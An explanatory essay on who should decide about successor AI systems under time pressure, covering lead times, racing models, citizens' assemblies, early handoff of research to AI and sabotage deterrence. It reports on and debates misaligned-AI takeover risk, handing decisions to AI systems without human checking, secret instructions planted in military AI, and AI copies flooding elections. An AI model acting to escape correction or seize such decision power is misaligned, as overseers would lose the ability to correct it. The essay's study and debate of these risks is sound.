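# Inclusive Deliberation or Speed: Who Should Decide About Successor AI Systems When Time Is Short

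## The decisions at stake and the time available

A successor system is an AI model built largely with the help of an earlier, less capable model. Before such a system exists, someone has to decide whether to build it, what to train it to serve and who may give it orders. Executives at a handful of companies now make most of these choices, and governments make a few. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether this should continue. Some think rivalry between companies and between countries leaves no time to consult anyone else. Others think people who had no say in such important choices will later resist them. The dispute is partly moral and partly factual, since it also depends on how long a leading company could wait without losing its lead and how quickly a large public can reach a decision.

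### How AI comes to build AI

Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes both engineering and research. Engineers write the code, run the computers and supervise the training. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and pick the next idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the company's own account of how much of both it has handed to its Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the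 scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

A company that has such a model uses it to help develop the next one, which is better at the job and helps develop the one after that. If each generation shortens the wait for its successor, progress compounds. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this compounding speeds up progress very sharply. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. In June, Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point and might never do so. Three months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

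People are still involved mainly to choose goals and check results, and the checking has begun to slow the work. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude produces so much of it. As models build their successors, flaws can compound along with abilities. The company worries that misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, is rare today but could become more frequent and harder to understand. A decision about one model therefore affects the models that follow. This is the reasoning behind the idea of a critical window, a period in which decisions about advanced AI have large effects that soon become hard to reverse.

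### Obedience first, values later

Developers have to pick an alignment target, which is whatever they train a system to serve. They could try to instil good values and let the system act on them, or they could build instruction-following AI, which does what its authorised users ask. Like a conscientious employee, it checks before taking a step they might not want and stops when told to.

The case for starting with instruction-following AI is mostly practical. Nobody has specified precisely enough for training what values a very powerful AI should pursue into the distant future, and people would not agree on them if somebody did. An AI that accepts correction gives its makers a chance to notice and repair mistakes. Customers also tend to pay for systems that do what they ask. An early plan might therefore be to build instruction-following AI, then use its help to work out what later systems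 should value. According to *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, instruction-following is already the main target in practice. The post is less optimistic than its author once was about how easy this will be to achieve. The plan also depends on people having months to question and retrain a system before the next level of ability, and an intelligence explosion would shorten those intervals.

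Postponing the decision about what AI should value makes it more urgent to decide whom AI should obey. That choice matters because rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and AI could replace them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even a dictator now needs supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and that those supporters can desert, whereas an army and civil service of obedient machines would not. Amodei similarly warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to reject.

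The second step of the plan also depends on the people who give the AI its instructions choosing to take it, and by then they would control the most capable tool in the world. Their promise to consult everyone later would be only as reliable as the means of enforcing it. Developers could build in some protection. For example, Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to respond to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers, but somebody must still decide which authority takes priority when they disagree. Training AI on values from the start would not remove the problem either, because somebody has to choose the values.

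### The decisions

Seven decisions recur in the debate. Several of them bundle smaller ones.

- Starting or halting a training run. This includes whether a finished model may go to work on its successor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal speed limits here. The proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model joins in AI research, and Anthropic has committed itself to 14, as Gould and Bostock (2026) note in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability).
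- Securing the model. A trained model is in essence a very large file of numbers, its weights, and a thief with the file and enough computers can run it. Amodei wants strong security to be a legal duty, with regular mock attacks to test it.
- Choosing the alignment target: instructions or values or some mixture, and whose.
- Barring illegitimate seizures of power. The culprit might be a head of government, a foreign state or an insider who hides secret instructions in a military system. Amodei's proposals include an off switch over autonomous weapons in the hands of judges or a legal review panel, and a ban on the domestic use of such weapons.
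- Granting access. A developer can offer a model to everyone, to selected customers or to its own staff alone. Amodei would have outside testers examine the most powerful models and let government block a release that poses unacceptable risks. He would also give anyone facing adverse government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.
- Handing off, which means letting AI systems take most strategic and research decisions without waiting for humans to check them.
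- Settling long-run matters, above all the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to think that long-run questions about the political rights of AI systems and the control of resources in space could arise early. AI systems may deserve political representation if they have moral standing, but a rule of one vote per running copy would let whichever systems copied themselves fastest win elections. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that expanded into space first could come to dwarf everyone else without attacking anybody.

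The seven also differ in whether anyone is clearly in charge. A company's leaders knowingly start a training run, but no one has comparable authority over asteroids. A handoff might happen without anyone deciding on it, if overworked reviewers approve a little more each month without reading it.

### The terms of the dispute

Inclusive deliberation is a process in which those affected, or people chosen to represent them, exchange reasons and influence the decision. The usual example is a citizens' assembly. Organisers draw perhaps a hundred people by lot so that the group resembles the population. Experts brief the members, who debate over several weekends before making recommendations. An opinion poll does not count, because respondents don't have to listen to each other, and neither does a consultation whose results the company or ministry ignores. A narrow decision is one that a small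 group, such as company leaders or a few officials, makes without inclusive deliberation.

Legitimacy has two senses that are often confused. In the sociological sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces to Max Weber, a decision-maker is legitimate if the people affected believe it has the right to decide. In the moral sense, it must actually have that right, whatever people believe. Suppose a popular AI company chooses the values of its next model and the public does not object. The company has sociological legitimacy but may lack moral legitimacy. If an elected parliament makes the same choice by fair procedures and half the country refuses to recognise the result, the parliament may have moral legitimacy but lacks sociological legitimacy among that half. Predictions of backlash concern sociological legitimacy, while complaints that a company had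 no right to decide concern moral legitimacy.

Lead time is how long the front-runner could pause before its nearest rival caught up. If a company with a six-month lead stops work in January, its rival catches up in July. Theft of the model weights could eliminate that lead overnight, so security matters even to people who care mainly about deliberation. Lead time also depends on who is being compared, since a company may be only weeks ahead of a domestic competitor while its country is further ahead of another country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

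Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer practically undo a choice of values, rules or rulers. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* gives the example of a constitution that advanced AI interprets and enforces. This would be like Americans summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle every constitutional dispute, with no appeal. Human judges die and their successors read old texts in new ways, but an AI enforcer need not change, so the arrangement could last indefinitely.

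### How many, how long and how openly

The number of people who decide, the time they take and how openly they do it can vary separately, but people who call a process "democratic" or "slow" often conflate them. In October 1962 President Kennedy and a small circle of advisers debated in secret for most of a week before announcing their response to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy, one of the participants, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites his recollection to show the danger of haste. The extra days improved the decision even though the group was small and closed. A large group can also decide quickly. In 2015 more than six million people in Greece voted on the terms of a financial rescue eight days after the prime minister called the referendum.

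Openness to the public also varies independently of whether outsiders take part. METR, an independent evaluator, obtained unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate, so the public could not check METR's reasoning.

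Arguments for letting a few people decide often support a different conclusion. A deadline is a reason to decide quickly, and the danger that a rival will copy a method is a reason to keep it secret, but neither shows by itself that five executives should decide rather than five hundred citizens. The three dimensions do constrain one another, however. Greek voters had little time to hear each other's reasons, so a quick vote of that kind has breadth but very little deliberation.

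### Months against years

The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes this comparison and gives an example of the problems that result. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not capture. The report says legislators face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

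Amodei describes the same mismatch more dramatically in his June essay. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei sells the technology he describes, so his forecast deserves some caution. The comparison with law-making does not depend on that forecast, since Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the existing record.

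Laws take years partly because legislatures are slow and partly because, for some of that time, nobody yet knows what to write. Amodei grants that governments often have good reason to move slowly, given how grave their powers are. He also recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought the risks were too ill-defined for detailed rules, so it backed laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 he wanted binding regulation modeled on aviation safety, and feared that governments' first moves were already at least a year behind.

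Governments do have faster instruments. A president can sign an executive order without waiting for Congress, but this is faster because fewer people decide. Other parts of public life can hardly be sped up. Anthropic observes that machine intelligence cannot make an election happen sooner than a constitution dictates, and that the world's arms-control inspection systems took decades to build. Meanwhile, METR's central estimate is that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Even if it took three times as long, legislators would have time for perhaps one major law.

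There are four responses to this shortage of time. Some people argue that a small, capable group must make the early choices quickly, because otherwise a less careful rival will make them. Others reply that the early choices determine who holds power afterwards, so the people affected must agree before those choices take effect. A third group wants to slow AI development so that deliberation can keep up, either through the pause that Lifland favours or the more modest pacing that Amodei prefers. A fourth would let a small group act at once, but only under strict limits and through provisional decisions that expire or must be reviewed unless a broader body renews them.

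## The case for fast decisions by a small group

The case for leaving the early decisions to a few people has five steps.

1. The window for deciding about successor systems is short.
2. A less careful rival is close behind the leader.
3. Broad processes take longer than the leader's lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than deciding narrowly.
5. So a few people must decide.

Hardly anyone defends all five in this bare form. Writers tend to defend one or two while arguing for some other recommendation, such as how hard the United States should compete with China or when a company should stop checking its AI systems' research. The conclusion depends mostly on the claim that losing the lead would be worse than letting a small group decide. That is much harder to show than that rivals are close, which is fairly easy.

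### How short the window is

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which is one reason to expect a short window. Many researchers expected an acceleration before there was much sign of one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

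Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. This may well slow economic change, but it does less to extend the time for decisions about successor AI systems, because a company can train a model, choose its alignment target and put it to work on its successor without building a new factory.

A better objection is that the length of the window is partly a choice. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by how much political will exists. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, and a determined US government might secure one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead of perhaps two to nine months, followed by a rapid and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant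 as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A company executive can reply that they cannot order international cooperation and have to plan for the politics they face. That is a fair reply for a company, and the short window is a good reason for it to prepare for hurried decisions. But governments could lengthen the window, so its shortness is a poor reason for them to accept such decisions.

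### Whether a careless rival is close behind

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which argues against racing, provides some of the best evidence that leads are short. It reports that on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models answered better, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Leads are hard to keep when efficient methods spread quickly, researchers change jobs, and many developers publish their models.

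When there are many developers, the least cautious one may determine what happens to everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 count of 72 projects aiming at human-level AI in 37 countries, with several of the projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

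But a close rival may still be careful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that claims of such a race come almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States. China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023. According to Abiri, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while they finished a compulsory security assessment.

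The rival's progress may also depend on the leader's. *AI 2040* has a supplement on alignment that Greenblatt co-wrote, and a summary of it, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, discusses the case in which China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. If American companies slowed down then, China would slow down too, and the delay would do the American companies almost no harm. In that situation, the sensible response to a close rival is to improve security.

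Defenders of speed can accept most of this. The careless rival could be another American company, and a country that is not racing today may start if it believes others are. But the unilateralist's curse is an awkward argument for them to use. If the danger is that one of ten small groups will misjudge the risk, the obvious remedy is to require some wider agreement before any of them proceeds.

### How racing wears down caution

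*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how rivalry affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

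A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability counts. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, and with n teams it wins one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until gain and loss balance, which happens at

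s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With μ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle on one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the risk disappears for two teams and drops to 60% for five.

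More knowledge usually raises the risk of disaster. The table gives this risk, calculated from the formulas with enmity at its maximum of 1 and μ at 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut its precautions. When all abilities are public, the leader also cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close, which is common. But if teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When μ, the importance of ability, is 5 and enmity is one half, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. And where enmity is low and ability matters little,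 it can be safer for teams to know each other's abilities than to know only their own.

The model leaves out a lot, since it assumes that teams choose only once, are all equally hostile to each other and learn nothing along the way. Still, it explains why a developer might skip public consultation even if its leaders valued it, because consultation takes time just as a safety test does. It does not show that they are right to skip it. In the example with two teams and a 50% risk, each team wins half the time and half of those wins end in disaster, so each can expect a payoff of one quarter. If both kept to complete safety, each could expect one half. Racing leaves both worse off, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. The model also does not distinguish between a team run by one chief executive and a team that answers to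 an elected assembly, because it treats each as a single player choosing s.

### Whether consultation fits inside the lead

The claim that broad processes are too slow compares a short company lead, which may last months, with a slow kind of broad process, major legislation, which usually takes years. Other broad processes can be much faster. The Greek referendum took only eight days, and organisers may be able to use AI to speed up deliberation as well.

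A public body can also settle rules before an emergency and apply them quickly during it. Abiri gives the example of American drug approval. After a 1992 law reformed the process and later acts extended the reforms, the regulator's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Firms that know the steps and deadlines can plan around them. The comparison is limited because drug companies don't have rivals whose products help develop their own successors. Rules written in advance also have to anticipate the right problem, which can be hard. Amodei recalls that in 2023 Anthropic considered the risks too ill-defined for detailed rules.

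Faster public consultation would not be enough if the bottleneck were human thought, a possibility raised in an argument by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

### The early-handoff argument

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt, February 2026) considers a company that must rush to hand over most of its research and strategy to AI systems. The related roadmap is for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months over its rivals. In that time, the company has to work out how to keep more capable models aligned and how to deal with outside threats, including less careful developers. Much of this work is conceptual, and no quick test can show whether a strategy is wise or an argument about a future system's motives is sound.

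One version of the argument uses rough estimates. Suppose a rival is three months from an intelligence explosion, and human researchers would need 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress to prepare for it safely. The work would then take 100 to 500 times as long as the time available. These figures are guesses, and the ratio changes considerably with them. For a company with a full year, the ratio would be 25 to 125.

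AI systems could conceivably do 25 years of work in the three months the company has. They might think 50 times as fast as people, and replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AI ones might add another factor of 10 to 20. Together, these would make the work at least 500 times faster, and working around the clock might add a factor of 3. But this only works if the systems do not have to wait for people. To check a piece of conceptual research, a person has to read it, learn its techniques and build up new intuitions, which is roughly as hard as doing the research. With good tools for supervision, research that people check might run at ten times human speed, so 25 years of work would still take two and a half years. The proposal is therefore to hand off early, to systems just capable enough for the job, and to let them act without waiting for approval.

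If this is right, a panel of five experts is also too slow, and the choice between five people and five hundred matters less than it seems. People still have to decide when to hand off, to which systems, and who may correct them afterwards. Redwood Research wants the systems to keep accepting correction from some group of people or human-run institution, perhaps a part of the US government. It also wants people to keep control of long-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with resources in space, so the argument gives no reason to settle those questions quickly. But a few people would probably choose, under pressure, who may correct the systems, and that choice could determine who has the power to settle everything else.

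The early-handoff argument also needs several assumptions that may be false:

- The leading company must be reasonable and willing to slow down for safety. A less conscientious company would probably race as fast as it could.
- The calculation treats a catastrophe after one month as no worse than a catastrophe after six. But in those five months governments might intervene, the rival might stumble, or diplomacy might work.
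- It sets aside the risk of a coup. Systems that are good at strategy and forecasting would also be good at helping a chief executive or head of government seize power illegitimately. Close human oversight offers little protection there, because the people plotting could change the safeguards.
- Companies may never make a deliberate handoff. The roadmap's authors expect them to keep building more capable models until people can no longer follow what is going on.

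A more general worry is that a long series of uncertain estimates may not justify an irreversible act. A simple rule, such as being transparent or refusing to do things likely to directly cause a catastrophe, may be a better guide.

Greenblatt tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that, after a good start, the AI systems would manage the risks, even with about a month of lead. Yet Redwood Research also warns that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be much better. The argument is advice for a company that has run out of alternatives, so it gives only weak support for fast decisions by a government that still has some.

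### Whether arriving first means arriving safely

If consultation would make the leader lose its lead, the case for narrow decisions depends on how bad that would be. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument in 2024, and Rendall and colleagues discuss it at length. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country level with its rival cannot. The leading country could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support. In its model, when everyone's abilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead allows more caution. Others argue that if democracies do not build the most powerful AI first, authoritarian governments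 will, and may use it to entrench surveillance and repression.

Abiri calls this the "race-to-safe-first" thesis and replies that a developer cannot count on keeping control of what it builds. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and people soon made many modified versions of it. That same year, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal work. An authoritarian government does not need to win the race if it can copy the winner's model and remove the safeguards. A leading developer that neglects security to finish first may therefore help its rival catch up.

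The leaks are good evidence against careless speed but weaker evidence against decisions by a small group, since three executives could decide in an afternoon to spend heavily on security. Abiri mainly argues against deregulation, but two supporting claims bear more directly on the value of a lead. The first is that an advantage of a few months is too brief to justify permanent risks. This is persuasive for ordinary software, but in an intelligence explosion a few months might contain several generations of models, and a short lead in time could become an enormous lead in ability. The second claim answers the argument that early movers would pull ahead in this way. Abiri cites cases such as chemical weapons and biotechnology, where early rules did not put the countries that followed them at a disadvantage. But chemical weapons, unlike AI systems in an intelligence explosion, do not help design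 their successors.

The other claim is that even the winner gains no security from the race, and other writers give stronger grounds for it. Rendall and colleagues point out that building safe AI takes longer than building AI without regard for safety, so a race tends to favour whoever skimps on safety. The winner may therefore not be the careful company the argument began with. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home, and China might attack to prevent that monopoly. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of losing control of AI under current race conditions at more than half.

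The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a responsible company doing its best with a lead of 1 to 12 months, and concludes that the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. It also discusses having the company lose on purpose by no longer making its models more capable, putting everything into safety research and offering the results to whoever overtook it. It considers chief executives very unlikely to agree to this and concedes that competitors might ignore the research, but warns that a company should be suspicious of the argument that competitors won't listen because it is so convenient.

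A lead can still be valuable. If a careful company would fail half the time and its rival nine times in ten, people should want the careful company ahead. But how much the lead is worth depends on the size of that difference and on whether the company would really use its lead for safety work. Currently, only the people asking for permission to decide have the inside knowledge to judge either.

### Whether the public knows enough

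Someone who doubts the argument from time may still think that leaving the public out loses little, because most people know too little about AI to decide well. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments to develop, and that most voters know relatively little about what they are voting on. A quick national poll about AI's values might also reward slogans and misinformation, or produce inoffensive answers that help no one.

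The objection that the public is uninformed is strongest on technical questions. A hundred people drawn by lot should not decide whether a test for hidden motives in an AI system is reliable. The objection is weaker when the question is how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster medical progress. Running an AI company does not make anyone an expert on that, and members of a citizens' assembly would be informed by the time they answered.

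People with relevant knowledge often have a stake in the answer, too. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, does not want power to go to well-informed executives either, and recommends eventually handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their minds for good reasons. Such systems could be more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and ours is probably making some too. People who merely consulted a wise AI would tend to ignore its advice where their errors were worst, and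 giving them a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess.

The essay gives several replies to the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity. Voters already delegate to representatives. People could keep control of the solar system while AI systems managed more distant resources. Most future minds may be digital, so a system run only by humans might exclude far more minds than it included. The essay also suggests that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Someone who thinks people have a right to a say in how others govern them will not accept that last reply, even if the AI is very wise.

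The essay's proposal is much more ambitious than Greenblatt's because it would hand AI systems the questions about values that Greenblatt reserves for people. It is also far less hurried, since before any general handoff developers would need strong evidence that the systems are aligned, stable in their preferences, good at philosophy, open to revising their values, and competent at lower-stakes work such as running a company. Some legal process should be able to reverse an early handoff. The essay is about whether to hand off rather than when, and its author concedes that Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president.

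Somebody would have to certify that a system had met these conditions, and whoever did so could choose one that shared their views. Bentham's Bulldog recognises the danger of a power grab and offers two safeguards. An international project could build the systems that will govern, or governments could hand over power only if models from several competing companies agreed. Either would need cooperation between rivals, and if the argument for speed is right, there is no time to arrange it.

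## The case that broad consent cannot be postponed

People who want broad consent before a company or government acts make a moral claim and a practical one. The moral claim is that people are owed a say in what will govern their lives. The practical claim is that decisions made without them will not last, because someone with the power to obstruct those decisions will do so. Either claim could be true without the other, since a dictator's decision may wrong everyone under it and still last for centuries, and a decision may fail because someone blocked it without any right to.

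The practical claim is harder for defenders of speed to dismiss. A chief executive who believes a careless rival is three months behind can agree that consultation would be fairer and still think it too dangerous. But acting alone is also dangerous if it would provoke a foreign attack or a law that halts the project.

### A right to a say

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, distinguish two kinds of reason for involving people in decisions about AI. On an outcome-based view, participation is valuable because it leads to better AI systems, so people lose their claim to it whenever experts would do better alone. Wielinga and Buijsman prefer a relational view, on which how a decision is made is also a way of treating the people it affects. On this view, someone who sets the conditions of other people's lives without listening to them fails to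 treat them as equals, even if those people like the result. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that a just society lets people take part in deciding the conditions under which they act.

Access to AI is no substitute for a say in how it is governed. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates the two and points out that a democratic process might well decide to limit access. A company that gives a billion people a free chatbot has spread the use of AI without giving any of them influence over the next model.

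The moral claim bears on timing because the first choice of alignment target could be locked in. Voters who dislike an ordinary policy can remove the government that made it. But if the first choice of alignment target settles who controls every later system, people consulted afterwards will have nothing left to decide. Wielinga and Buijsman nonetheless accept that there will be trade-offs, and claim only that a fair procedure can sometimes outweigh a better result. Someone who faces a real risk of death from a careless developer may reasonably care more about being protected than about being consulted.

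### Backlash, defection and hidden errors

The online essay *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* states the practical claim bluntly, warning that a good rule made by a bad process "will be resisted, gamed, and eventually abandoned". Its author helped run Arbitrum, a blockchain organisation whose members vote with digital tokens. This experience supports the claim only loosely, because Arbitrum's problem was unequal influence more than exclusion. Members could vote, but only about a tenth did, and people with many tokens got their way. To show that exclusion itself leads to decisions being undone, critics of exclusion have to explain who would undo them and how.

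A company that consults nobody about a successor AI system could lose more time to public backlash than it saved. Suppose it decides alone how much risk to take, and most people learn of the decision when the system disables a hospital network. Nobody asked them to weigh that risk against the benefits, so they have no reason to see the harm as a risk they accepted. Politicians compete to respond within weeks, without a draft law that specialists and affected groups have already debated. They therefore choose a simple measure, such as a ban on large data centres, which stops safety research along with reckless training.

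Some of the anxiety that could contribute to such a response already exists. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) describes a meeting in New Jersey where voters questioned their member of Congress about self-improving machines. But anger after a disaster may fade before a legislature acts, or the law may arrive after the system has changed irreversibly. Consultation would not prevent that anger, though it might leave a better law ready to pass.

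Defection takes far fewer people. A frontier company depends on researchers who know which methods work and why. If they think their employer has no right to gamble with everyone's lives, they can resign, warn the public or take their knowledge to a competitor. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. A petition is much milder than a walkout, but this one shows that many employees don't want to leave the pace of that research to their employers.

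Allies can defect as well. American developers rely on advanced chips from Taiwan, and the factories there rely on Dutch machines. An allied government that expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it dependent on the United States could hold back supplies or stop enforcing export controls against China. It would seriously harm itself by doing so, so a threat is more likely than a complete break. Even a threat could delay the leader by weeks, and the case for speed depends on weeks mattering.

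Secrecy causes a different kind of failure, in which outsiders don't object to a mistake because they can't see it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race rewards companies for hiding important ideas from competitors, while public deliberation and accountability require openness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a model. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 83%. If they all have the same training and blind spots, the chance may be little better than 30%. A flaw they miss can pass into the model's successors.

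A developer could admit a few outside reviewers bound by confidentiality, which would recover much of the benefit without helping competitors. But the reviewers would need someone willing and able to act on their findings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is little point in learning that a system is unsafe if nobody can stop its development.

### A rival state with reason to attack

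The most dangerous form of resistance would come from another country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

By their reasoning, China would have cause to sabotage an American project that was close to superintelligence. If the Americans kept control of the AI, they might gain a military advantage so large that China survived only at their mercy. If they lost control, the AI might destroy China along with everyone else. Evidence that American engineers are careful would offer little comfort, because it makes loss of control less likely but American dominance more likely. There would also be reason to act early, since a more capable AI could help defend the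 project that produced it. China could begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. Any other capable state that fears subordination can reason the same way, so the leader is safe only if all of them hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutually assured AI malfunction, after mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying to dominate others, and want governments to make the standoff more stable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat the central prediction that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome.

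The prediction depends on what the weaker state believes and what it can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons for doubt:

- Domination may require a very large lead. A country at the fifteenth level of AI capability might be helpless against one at the thirtieth but quite safe against one at the sixteenth, and so have no reason to panic.
- The weaker state may prefer theft to sabotage. On a five-level scale of security, in which only the top level stops the best-resourced spies, observers generally put AI companies at the second or third.
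- If defences improve until hacking no longer works, missiles become the only remaining threat. A state might then risk nuclear war by striking a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous training run was under way there.
- Sabotage of large data centres would not stop progress in algorithms and chips. In time, developers might no longer need such centres, so deterrence would probably delay superintelligence without preventing it.

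The threat of attack is a limited argument for broad consent, because it gives the leader a reason to seek terms with rival governments but not to consult the public. A citizens' assembly in Ohio would not reassure China if it only discussed how the United States should use its monopoly.

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple game to explain when such terms might be possible. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The table shows their payoffs as supporters of racing see them, alongside the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think are more accurate. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so their exact sizes don't matter.

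| | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

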